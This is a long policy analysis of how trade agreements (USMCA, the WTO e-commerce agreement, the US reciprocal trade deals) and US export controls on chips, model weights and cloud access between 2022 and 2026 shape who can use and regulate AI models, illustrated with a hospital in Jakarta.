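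The company has a better argument under USMCA. Running a model means carrying out a fixed series of calculations with its weights, which resembles the agreement's definition of an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps". But article 19.16 protects an algorithm only as expressed in source code, and developers normally store the weights in a separate file that the code loads. The regulator should therefore win, though its case is weaker than under CPTPP. Even then, the developer might need an American export licence to give the regulator its own copy of the weights in Mexico.

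The third demand, to see the training code, is the hardest to defend. Engineers write this code to prepare the data and adjust the weights, and it is source code in the ordinary sense. Under CPTPP, the regulator could reply that a program a company uses only in its own laboratory is not mass-market software. USMCA's rule is not limited to mass-market software, so the regulator would need a narrower argument. Article 19.16 bars a government from demanding a program's code as a condition of selling "that software", and the company sells the model, not the program that trained it. This reading fits the text, but a tribunal might think it too clever. Demanding the code that runs the model for customers would be a clearer breach.

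Mexico could also rely on the exception for specific investigations. If a model gave dangerous advice, the regulator could open an inquiry and demand the training code. It is less clear whether the exception covers a check on every new model before release. Irion thinks it covers only individual cases, after a product is in use. Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a legal scholar, agrees in the Canadian magazine Policy Options and compares the clause to a treaty that kept Canada's health ministry from inspecting drug factories.

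However, the exception includes the words "inspection" and "examination", neither of which implies that something has gone wrong. A regulator that opened a separate file on each model could argue that each file was a specific examination. A panel might still see a demand made of every developer as a general condition of sale. Mexico could reduce that risk by testing every model through its API and asking for code only when a model fails. The exception also covers only regulators and courts, so it wouldn't protect a law that required companies to open their code to private auditors or university researchers.

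The CPTPP's article on source code lets a government require a company to modify its code, but has no exception for requiring access to it. Irion reads the article this way, as do Jones and colleagues, and they seem to be right, although the Software Freedom Law Center read it as allowing disclosure that regulations require. To require access, a government would have to show that the software falls outside the article or use the treaty's general exceptions, which Jones and colleagues expect to give it little room.

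It is also unclear whether source code protections cover written documentation. A regulator that asks for a plain-language account of how a model works isn't asking for code, but a company might argue that the account reveals a protected algorithm. The digital trade agreement between Britain and Ukraine addresses this with a footnote excluding descriptions of an algorithm "in prose". USMCA has no such footnote. Canada has avoided the question so far because its 2023 code of conduct on generative AI, described in Brookings' *Trade in a digital interoperability era*, is voluntary, and its AI bill died in January 2025.

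There is little evidence that the clause has constrained regulators. Jones and colleagues cite a press report that the EU narrowed regulators' access to source code in its AI Act to match its trade commitments. New Zealand stopped negotiating source-code clauses after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that the CPTPP clause did not adequately address concerns about bias in algorithms and training data. Both cases suggest that the clause works mainly by making officials cautious when they draft laws. ICPA has found no completed panel report on any part of USMCA's digital chapter.

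### The American reversal of October 2023

The same dispute reached the WTO, where 76 members had agreed in January 2019 to negotiate rules on electronic commerce. The United States, the EU, Japan, Canada and others wanted a source-code clause. China and a number of developing countries opposed it.

In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew American support for proposals on source code, data flows, the location of servers and equal treatment of digital products. According to Jones and colleagues, the administration reasoned that such rules could limit the room governments need to regulate AI and other digital technologies. Critics of the technology industry had been asking for this. *Big Tech's Big Con*, from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, had urged American negotiators to reject the industry's digital trade agenda in separate Indo-Pacific talks so that Congress could still regulate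 AI and protect privacy.

Ron Wyden, the Democratic senator who then chaired the committee responsible for trade, said that the decision would help China, and the US Chamber of Commerce also objected. Their worry was reasonable because the United States had led the campaign for these rules, and without it the other supporters had little chance of overcoming China's opposition.

The withdrawal also affected foreign users of American models. Under a WTO agreement modelled on USMCA, the United States would have promised dozens of countries not to restrict transfers, though a security exception might have weakened that promise. Without the agreement, the United States kept its freedom to regulate at home and could still restrict foreign access to American models.

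The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, put much less weight on leaving room for regulation. It sought digital commitments from individual countries and criticised its partners' rules. In March 2026, according to Policy Options, the US Trade Representative's annual report on trade barriers named Canada's plans for a sovereign cloud (cloud services under national control) for the first time. At the WTO, the administration concentrated on tariffs.

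### The WTO agreement and the lapsed duty ban

Negotiators settled the text of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce in July 2024. It covers consumer protection, electronic payments, data protection and measures to ease digital trade, and it gives developing countries extra time to apply some provisions. ITIF calls it a much weaker version of USMCA's digital trade chapter because it neither guarantees data flows nor bans localisation. The agreement also has no source-code clause. A country could join and still forbid its hospitals to send patient records to a foreign model, so the agreement does little for access to such models.

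It does contain a permanent promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. WTO members had made a similar temporary promise in 1998 and renewed it at every ministerial conference. At the March 2026 conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States wanted to make that promise permanent. Brazil and Turkey opposed a compromise draft that would have extended it for five years. The temporary promise lapsed on 30 March, according to the World Economic Forum article *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Junio, 2026).

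India argued that the old ban on duties covered only the transmission, while the United States argued that it also covered the content, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank critical of the agreement. If the American view was right, WTO members not bound by other agreements are now free to charge a duty on a software download, which could include a set of model weights. It is less clear whether a model's answer would also count, since it is a service and countries rarely put tariffs on services. A government would also need a way to measure what crosses the border, and the centre says Indonesia is the only country that requires companies to report digital imports. A duty would raise the price of a subscription, but the Jakarta hospital could still buy one.

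Members also failed to reach the consensus needed to bring the Agreement on Electronic Commerce into the WTO. On 28 March, 66 members announced they would apply it among themselves in the meantime (ITIF and ICPA count 67). They account for about 70% of world trade, according to Junio. Once 45 members accept the agreement, it takes effect for those that have accepted it. Six countries that had taken part in the talks, including Chile, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, did not endorse the plan.

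The interim arrangement has a legal weakness because the agreement sends disputes to the WTO's dispute system, which can hear cases only under WTO agreements. As the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives explains, the signatories have yet to define an alternative. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer has invited countries to join a separate American-backed agreement on duties alone, and several of the new bilateral deals commit the partner to supporting a permanent ban.

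### The USMCA review

USMCA runs for 16 years and requires a joint review after six. At that review, on 1 July 2026, the United States refused to extend it unchanged, while Mexico and Canada supported another 16 years. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) explains that the three governments must now hold a review every year until they agree to extend the agreement or it expires on 1 July 2036. Their leaders can extend it at any time by confirming in writing. Article 19.16 remains in force, and its opponents and supporters can argue for changing it at each annual review.

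Technology companies want a stronger text. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, told the US government that foreign markets typically provide more than half of most members' revenue (CCIA, 2025). According to Policy Options, the association asked for a new AI annex barring governments from making companies disclose the inner workings of their AI systems as a condition of market access. *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations*, by the American consumer group Public Citizen, reports that the proposed ban covers requests for information on weights. The request suggests that the industry doesn't trust article 19.16 to protect it.

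The companies have a serious security argument. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copy, so each regulator that holds a copy adds a risk. This supports controlled inspection on the developer's own computers, but it doesn't justify a ban on asking for information about weights, which Public Citizen says auditors may need to find security flaws or check safety claims.

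Some lawmakers want to weaken or remove the clause. In a letter to Greer, Members of Congress (2025) asked him to eliminate or revise provisions that would limit their authority to regulate large technology companies. On 22 July 2026 Senator Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky asked him to remove the source-code protections from any revised agreement. They also asked whether officials had discussed algorithm secrecy with technology executives, and gave him until 5 August to answer.

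Critics in Congress probably overstate how far the clause limits American lawmakers. In the United States, article 19.16 protects software that Canadians or Mexicans own, so Congress could require an American developer to disclose its code without breaching the article. A law that covered every developer might breach it when applied to a Canadian one, and lobbyists could use that to attack the whole law. The clause limits Canada and Mexico much more, because most of the frontier models their regulators might want to examine are American.

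Bajgiran wants Canada to seek an exception for preventive audits by labour and consumer regulators, limited to defined types of system. He also warns that the industry's proposal tends to become the American position, and describes the annex as something the United States is already proposing. The evidence doesn't support that description. The trade-barriers report he relies on took up the industry's complaint about sovereign clouds, which is a different subject, and ICPA has found no published government proposal on source code, weights or training data.

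*Reinforce, Don't Reopen*, a paper by Diego Marroquín Bitar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends leaving the digital chapter alone and adding a separate side letter on AI, with common definitions of risk and mutual recognition of safety standards. Mexico could then accept a test carried out in the United States and would have less reason to ask for the code. Marroquín Bitar also wants the United States to guarantee the continuity of digital services, because its partners fear that it could cut off those services. This guarantee would address a risk to access that the source-code debate leaves out, but the United States would give up leverage it has been using.

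Trade pressure may settle these questions before any panel rules on them. During trade talks with the United States in June 2025, Canada agreed to repeal its digital services tax, and the repeal became law in March 2026. No USMCA panel had ruled on whether the tax was lawful. Canada could also drop a rule on AI audits under pressure, even if article 19.16 allowed it.

The United States and Mexico held three rounds of talks between May and July 2026, and the third included electronic payments. They had planned a fourth for September, but on 16 October Mexico's economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, said only that he hoped it would happen by the end of the year. Canada suspended its talks with the United States in August, saying it would not compromise on protecting French and Canadian culture. The two countries have since imposed new trade restrictions on each other. The US Trade Representative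 is taking comments for the 2027 review until 12 January.

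## Export controls extend from chips to model weights and cloud access, 2022 to 2026

While trade negotiators argued about source code, BIS widened its controls on AI chips, beginning with China in 2022. In January 2025 it issued a rule that rationed chips to most of the world and controlled the weights of the most advanced models. BIS never enforced that rule, but American policy still centers on who may own large numbers of chips and who may use them over a network, the same two questions the rule addressed.

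### Chips for China, 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It wanted to keep Chinese military and intelligence services from building AI for weapons, planning and surveillance. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, BIS put the rule into effect before the public comment period ended so that buyers could not stockpile chips. In October 2023 BIS adjusted the technical thresholds and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries. It also began to require a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Brazilian and Polish companies, for example, could still buy unlimited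 numbers of chips.

### The Diffusion Rule

BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country, with exceptions for certain recipients. BIS reasoned that training a frontier model takes a large cluster of chips, so a government that limits large clusters also limits who can make such models. Weights needed their own control because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere immediately.

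The rule divided the world into three groups. The first consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain, Germany and Canada. Companies based in these countries could generally buy chips without a licence, but they had to certify that they would not, without permission, pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent such companies enough computing power to train a controlled model. The last group was Macau and the embargoed countries, where BIS would normally refuse a licence. All other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, formed the middle group.

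BIS put a country in the first group if its government had measures against diversion (the illegal passing-on of chips) and its companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. The groups did not follow existing trade agreements. Canada was in the first group and Mexico was in the middle one, although both had signed USMCA. Ten of the EU's 27 members were in the first group.

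For the middle group, the rule set a quota on how many chips each country could import from 2025 to 2027. The WTO's goods treaty normally forbids export quotas, so the United States would have had to rely on the security exception. Using it against a country such as Switzerland might have been hard to defend, given how the 2019 panel on Russia's transit restrictions read "emergency in international relations". American lawyers could still have pointed to the chips' military uses.

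### What Indonesia could have imported

BIS measured chips by their "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip at the time, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Dividing the rule's limits by that figure gives the number of H100s that could have gone to Indonesia, a middle-group country.

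| Route | Limit in TPP | Roughly how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National quota after security assurances from the government | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Each approved national operator, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Each approved national operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

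If the Jakarta hospital had wanted 500 H100s to run an open-weight model on its own premises, it could have bought them without a licence, provided it bought directly from an exporter and certified that it was under the yearly limit. The White House said when it announced the rule that such small orders would not count against a country's quota.

An Indonesian cloud company ordering 20,000 H100s would have needed a licence, and the order would have used 40% of the national quota. A second order of that size would have left about 10,000 chips for the rest of the country until the end of 2027. The company would have had to show a purchase order for the full amount, and its licence would generally have lasted a year, so it could not easily have reserved quota it did not intend to use. Once the quota ran out, the government could have offered the United States security assurances, or the company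 could have applied to become an approved operator.

Fifty thousand H100s in one cluster, running at a third of their top speed, would take about ten weeks to carry out 10^26 operations, the training threshold above which the rule controlled a model's weights. The 1,700 chips allowed to a single buyer each year would take more than five years at the same speed. Indonesian companies could therefore have run models freely and trained small ones, but only a national effort that pooled most of the quota could have come near the frontier of early 2025. BIS intended this, and said the quotas would let these countries develop any model "short of the frontier".

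### Approved data centres and the control on weights

The largest allowances went to data-centre operators that BIS had approved in advance. An operator based in the first group could apply for approval to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but it could place no more than 25% of its total computing power outside the first group, and no more than 7% in any single country there. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An operator based in a middle-group country could apply for approval country by country. Its allowance was separate from the national quota and rose each quarter until 2027. BIS set the allowance to keep the operator about 12 months behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models.

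In return, operators had to meet security standards for their computer systems, buildings and staff. The benchmark for computer security was FedRAMP High, the controls that the US government requires of cloud companies handling its most sensitive unclassified data. Applicants also had to disclose their dealings with the governments and armed forces of embargoed countries, and identify the other companies that helped run a site. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval. Operators with worldwide approval had to tell BIS 180 days before they shipped chips to a new data centre. Some of these requirements would have begun only in January 2026.

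The rule also created the first American export control written specifically for model weights. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the recipient was based in the first group. Open-weight models were exempt. Training computation is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a developer that learned to train strong models with less computation would have escaped the control.

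The rule added no restrictions on using a model through an application or an API. The doctor in Jakarta could therefore have kept sending questions to a closed model in an American data centre, but installing the model near Jakarta could have required a licence for its weights.

### Eighteen months in limbo

Nvidia, other companies, and some American allies and partners objected to the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks.

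BIS continued to enforce the older chip licence requirements for China and other listed countries, and for companies abroad with Chinese parents, according to the law firm Covington (2026). In guidance issued alongside the announcement, BIS warned that supplying chips or cloud services to train models for Chinese companies might need a licence if the supplier knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

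The Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations because an agency cannot normally repeal a regulation by press release. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to decide whether the Commerce Department should have submitted the announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new rule cannot take effect until the agency submits it to both houses, which can then vote it down. The department replied that the press release only began the process of rescission. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May, GAO accepted this argument for the planned rescission but rejected it for the refusal to enforce. The refusal already applied to every exporter and required no further step, so GAO treated it as a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

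The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. An exporter who had relied on the press release could in theory face a penalty, because the government has five years to bring a case. The risk was probably small while the same administration remained in office, since GAO can't order an agency to enforce a rule.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. This removed the national quotas and the special category for model weights. The Commerce Department had suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, even though that category was not in force. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies two parts of the Diffusion Rule that survive. One is an exception that lets manufacturers move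 chips through their supply chains, and the other lets BIS control advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going.

The November rule is stricter for some countries than the previous policy. BIS now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud provider can therefore install chips in Indonesia without a licence, while an Indonesian competitor has to apply for one. Indonesia is on the list even though it promised in its February trade agreement to align with American export controls. BIS has also said that it may respond with import restrictions if countries tolerate evasion, which would make trade policy a tool for enforcing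 export controls.

### A draft rule that tied chips to investment

Between the two rules, the Commerce Department considered making large chip exports conditional on the buyer investing in the United States, and sent a draft to other agencies in late February 2026. *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* (Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters) describes tiers based on Nvidia's GB300, a much faster chip than the H100. Orders of up to 1,000 chips would have received quick approval. Buyers for medium-sized projects would have had to seek permission before applying for a licence, disclose their business activities and admit American inspectors. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more chips in one country would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its order would have depended on talks between the two governments.

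The model for this was a set of licences for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which reportedly required a dollar of investment in the United States for each dollar spent on AI infrastructure at home. Under the same terms, a government elsewhere that wanted its own data centre would have had to find twice the capital, which many middle-income countries could not have done. Tom's Hardware concludes that the terms would have doubled the cost of a large project, but that overstates the burden, because the investor gets an asset and may earn a profit on it.

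The draft disappeared from the government's regulatory website in March 2026. An American official told Reuters that it had never gone beyond an early stage. The Diffusion Rule had mainly required security measures from buyers, but this draft would also have required money, which does nothing to prevent chip smuggling or misuse.

The United States has loosened its controls on selling some chips to China. Since January 2026, according to Covington, BIS has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips there case by case, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse. An exporter's licensed sales of a chip to China cannot exceed half of what it has shipped of the same chip to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips first, so foreign-made chips have to enter the United States and presumably face a 25% tariff. Because a chip's owner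 and its user are often different companies, BIS also requires the Chinese buyer to verify its own customers well enough to keep military users from reaching the chips over a network.

### Whether renting a chip is exporting it

Under the regulations, an export is mainly a shipment or transmission out of the country. When a company in Shanghai rents time on a chip in Malaysia, the chip does not move. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three advisory opinions in which BIS applied this definition to cloud services.

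In 2009 BIS considered a provider whose customers used rented computing power to produce controlled technical data. It decided that if a customer sent the data abroad, the customer, not the provider, was the exporter. In 2011 it used the same reasoning to decide that the provider did not need licences for foreign technicians on its staff in the United States who could see customers' data, since the provider was not exporting that data. In a 2014 opinion, BIS concluded that software was not exported when customers used it through the internet without downloading it.

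The doctor in Jakarta is in much the same position as the customers in the 2014 opinion, because she uses the model in the cloud and never receives the weights. On that reading, an American company needs no export licence to let her use the model, unless its answers contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a restricted chip. However, BIS was answering particular companies about ordinary software and did not have frontier models in mind.

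After 2022, these opinions meant that a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 without a licence could lawfully rent thousands of them in another country. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that this helped data-centre businesses grow in parts of Southeast Asia and the Middle East, where operators bought chips and rented them to customers in embargoed countries.

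### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress call this the cloud loophole, and the Remote Access Security Act is their main attempt to close it. The House of Representatives passed a first version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Act would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS may regulate and leave BIS to decide which items and users, if any, need a licence.

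The House and Senate texts differ greatly in scope. The House text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as access by "a foreign person" over a network to an item under American jurisdiction, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This definition applies to foreigners of any nationality. During the debate, Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, which describes the Senate version rather than the text the House was about to pass.

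The Senate bill covers only users connected with those four countries, including Hong Kong and Macau, and only items on the Commerce Department's control list. It also applies only to "infrastructure as a service", in which a customer rents basic computing power and runs its own software on it. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis of both texts, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wants the Senate to add platform services, in which the provider manages the machines and gives customers tools for training a model. Without that change, a Chinese company could move its training to a managed service that the law wouldn't cover.

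A third kind of cloud service, "software as a service", means using a finished program over the internet, which is how most people use closed models. IAPS thinks the House text covers it and would give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. Under that text, BIS could require a licence before an American company served the Jakarta hospital, if the Secretary had made the finding about risk. Under the Senate text it could not, both because Indonesia is not a named country and because the hospital is not renting infrastructure. For most of the world's users, this difference matters more than the bill's effect on China.

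IAPS does not treat the wider power as a reason to leave software out. It suggests that Congress could use the law to state what BIS may and may not control, so that officials rely less on powers designed for other purposes. That would be an improvement if Congress wrote real limits, but the House text contains few beyond the Secretary's own finding and a duty to keep two congressional committees informed.

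Freshfields reported on 30 July 2026 that the Act was still awaiting a vote in the Senate, and thought Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a smaller bill addressing the same concern, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

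### The November rule on rented computing

BIS issued a rule on remote access in November 2026, before the Senate had acted. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule keeps the existing definition of an export but requires a seller to obtain a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equal to about 760 H100s, to companies based in Macau or an embargoed country. The threshold applies to the combined computing power of data centres that share their work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's order between linked sites.

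The condition still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get one. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

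Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule considerably narrows the old cloud opinions without overturning them. The rule works through shipments to foreign data centres, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips that have never left the United States. Closing that gap would probably still require the Remote Access Security Act. The rule also does not affect a hospital in Jakarta that only uses a model.

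### How well the chip controls have worked

A proper test of the controls would compare the computing power Chinese companies have with what they would have had without them, but nobody can observe the latter. Most of the available evidence consists of estimates of how much computing power the companies have.

The largest known way around the controls is to rent chips abroad. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies could be using the equivalent of 670,000 H100s remotely in 2026, which would raise China's total access to advanced computing power by about 60%. Those figures imply that China had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s of its own and rented more than a third of the combined total. The estimate depends on press and industry reports of rental deals, so it could be much too high or too low. The rentals are some evidence that the controls have had an effect, since Chinese companies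 would have less reason to rent so much abroad if they could buy the chips freely.

Smuggling is probably a smaller leak, but harder to measure. In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

Sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad are a third leak. BIS had cited reports of such purchases in justifying the Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that these sales needed a licence, and that companies could keep operating the chips they already had. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, infers that American companies had been selling to these subsidiaries illegally. This is plausible, since the government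 would have had little reason to address chips already in use if none had been sold. The guidance does not show how many chips were involved or whether the sellers knew they were breaking the law. FDD blames the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, but by Covington's account the separate licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents never lapsed, which would mean that the existing rule was not enforced.

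In January 2026, just as the United States became willing to license H200s, the Chinese government reportedly told companies that it would not approve imports of them, with exceptions for uses such as academic research. This suggests that the controls hurt China less than their supporters hoped, since a government desperate for chips would be unlikely to turn them away. But China may have accepted a shortage for a few years to guarantee Huawei a market.

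The evidence suggests that the controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to own advanced chips but have done much less to stop them from training models. Chinese developers still release open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by only months. The November rule addresses rented computing, the largest known way around the controls, but its deadline for existing data centres has not yet passed, so it is too early to see any effect.

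In August 2026 Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner proposed a bill that may produce better data. It would require the US government to assess China's chips, data centres, computing capacity and evasion of export controls every year for three years, according to Prokerala's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). The first assessment would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

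## Digital clauses in the US reciprocal trade agreements, 2025 to 2026

On 2 April 2025 President Trump declared a national emergency over the trade deficit and announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most trading partners. Governments that wanted a lower rate had to offer concessions, and the US Trade Representative (USTR) asked many of them for promises on data, cloud services and source code. The resulting treaties are called Agreements on Reciprocal Trade. Malaysia and Cambodia signed first, on 26 October 2025, according to USTR's *The United States and Bangladesh Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). Jordan became the tenth partner on 21 July 2026.

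### What the partners promise

CCIA's industry guide *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (August 2026) quotes the digital clauses of all ten agreements, and the table summarises them. "Adequate" means that the partner accepts American data protection as good enough for personal data to be sent to the United States.

| Partner and signing date | Data transfer | Localisation and cloud services | Discrimination against US digital services | Source code |
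|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Oct 2025 | Across "trusted borders", with protections | No clause | Banned, but Malaysia keeps a right to regulate in the public interest | Protected, with the widest exceptions |
| Cambodia, Oct 2025 | Across "trusted borders" | No clause | Banned | Protected |
| El Salvador, Jan 2026 | Across "trusted borders"; US adequate | Accepts US-certified clouds in public purchasing; allows credit data in the cloud | Banned | Protected |
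| Guatemala, Jan 2026 | Across "trusted borders"; US adequate | Accepts US-certified clouds in public purchasing | Banned | Protected |
| Argentina, Feb 2026 | US adequate | No clause | Banned | Protected, except in public purchasing |
| Bangladesh, Feb 2026 | Accepts international privacy certificates | No clause | Banned for digital products | Protected against involuntary transfer, except in public purchasing |
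| Taiwan, Feb 2026 | Across "trusted borders" | No clause | Banned | Protected |
| Indonesia, Feb 2026 | Across "trusted borders", with protection; US adequate | Limits on requiring local processing | Banned | Protected, except in public purchasing |
| Ecuador, 2026 | Across "trusted borders"; will try to find the US adequate by the end of 2026 | No clause | Banned | Protected, except in public purchasing |
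| Jordan, Jul 2026 | Across "trusted borders" | No clause | Banned | Protected |

The adequacy promises would probably help ordinary users most. A clinic in Guatemala could send a patient's history to a model in an American data centre without meeting any further condition for the transfer. But the promise covers only the United States, so it would not help if the provider answered Guatemalan queries from a data centre in Brazil.

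El Salvador and Guatemala also agreed that a cloud service certified under the US government's FedRAMP programme meets any certification rule they set for public contracts. A public hospital could then buy a model hosted on a certified American cloud without waiting for a second certificate. USMCA's data-flow clause, by contrast, excludes government procurement. Guatemala must also take steps to restrict central government contracts for suppliers from countries with which it has no free trade agreement, such as China. Malaysia will stop requiring American cloud providers to pay 6% of their Malaysian revenue into a domestic fund.

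None of the ten agreements contains a general ban on data localisation requirements like the one in USMCA. Indonesia's comes closest. Under an annex published by the World Trade Institute, a research centre in Bern, Indonesia must refrain from imposing "requirements to process data onshore, particularly in the financial space", provided that its authorities keep immediate, direct, complete and ongoing access to data held abroad.

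This promise probably does not override the Health Law's requirement that the Jakarta hospital's data be processed in Indonesia. The word "particularly" suggests that the promise extends beyond finance, but Indonesia has two good counterarguments. The promise sits in an article about payment networks and card chips. And in the next article Indonesia agrees not to adopt "or maintain" rules on where American insurers keep their data, so the negotiators knew how to cover existing rules when they wanted to. Even on the broader reading, an American provider would have to give Indonesian authorities direct access to patients' queries stored abroad, and many providers might refuse.

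### Which borders are trusted

Eight of the ten agreements limit the data-flow promise to "trusted borders". The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025) does not define the phrase or specify who decides which borders qualify. Neither do the agreements with Indonesia, Taiwan and Jordan.

The American border must presumably count as trusted, since the clause would otherwise have no effect. Other borders are less certain. An American company may well serve Jakarta from a data centre in Singapore, and the Indonesia agreement does not specify whether Indonesia must trust Singapore's border too. The partner country decides first, because the obligation is its own. But the United States can decide for itself that the partner has breached that obligation, and no tribunal can overrule either country.

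The clause sets a minimum for digital trade with the United States and does not exclude Chinese AI services, so a partner can still let its hospitals send records to Shanghai. If Indonesia used the phrase to admit American services and block similar Chinese ones, China could complain under the most-favoured-nation duty in GATS, and Indonesia would have to justify the difference, perhaps on privacy grounds.

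Other clauses could exclude Chinese services more directly. If the United States restricts imports of a foreign good or service and considers the restriction relevant to its security, it can notify Malaysia, which must then adopt a measure with "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for one. An American ban on a Chinese chatbot could therefore lead to a Malaysian ban. Indonesia has a similar duty, but only for concerns that both governments have identified. Jordan has more freedom because it chooses its own measures.

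Taiwan accepted the strictest terms. Its agreement is AIT and TECRO's *Agreement Between the American Institute in Taiwan*. These two offices handle relations between the governments, which have no formal diplomatic ties. Taiwan must phase out technology from "countries of concern" and keep it out of critical digital infrastructure, including cloud systems and internet data centres. Read literally, this could stop a Taiwanese cloud company from hosting a Chinese open-weight model, even though the user's data would stay in Taiwan. Taiwan must also avoid science and technology cooperation with the authorities of those countries, especially on AI. Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) interprets this as ruling out science and technology agreements with China.

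### A source-code clause that may cover weights

The ten source-code clauses go further than USMCA's. A partner may not require an American company, as a condition of doing business, to transfer or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge". Under USMCA, a regulator could argue that model weights are neither source code nor an algorithm expressed in it. That argument would fail under the reciprocal agreements, because weights that a developer keeps secret are proprietary knowledge by almost any definition. The agreements already contain much of what CCIA wants from a new AI annex to USMCA.

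All ten agreements include an exception that lets a regulator or court demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation or examination. The exception does not mention weights or training data, so a Jordanian regulator investigating a model that had given dangerous drug advice could use it to see the code but not the weights. The regulator could still argue that it needs no exception to demand the weights, because an order made in a single investigation is not a condition of doing business.

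Safety testing through an API is also less legally secure under these agreements than under USMCA. A company might object that a compulsory test gives the regulator "access to a particular technology". For ordinary testing, it should still be enough to reply that a tester sees only what any customer sees. Malaysia has the most room to require testing, because its exceptions also cover software used in critical infrastructure and prudential rules for financial companies.

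CCIA writes that most of the agreements exempt government procurement from this clause, but the clauses it quotes do so only for Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador, Indonesia and Malaysia. If a Taiwanese or Jordanian ministry required bidders to install their model weights on its servers, an American company could at least argue that the tender broke the agreement.

### Rival agreements and export controls

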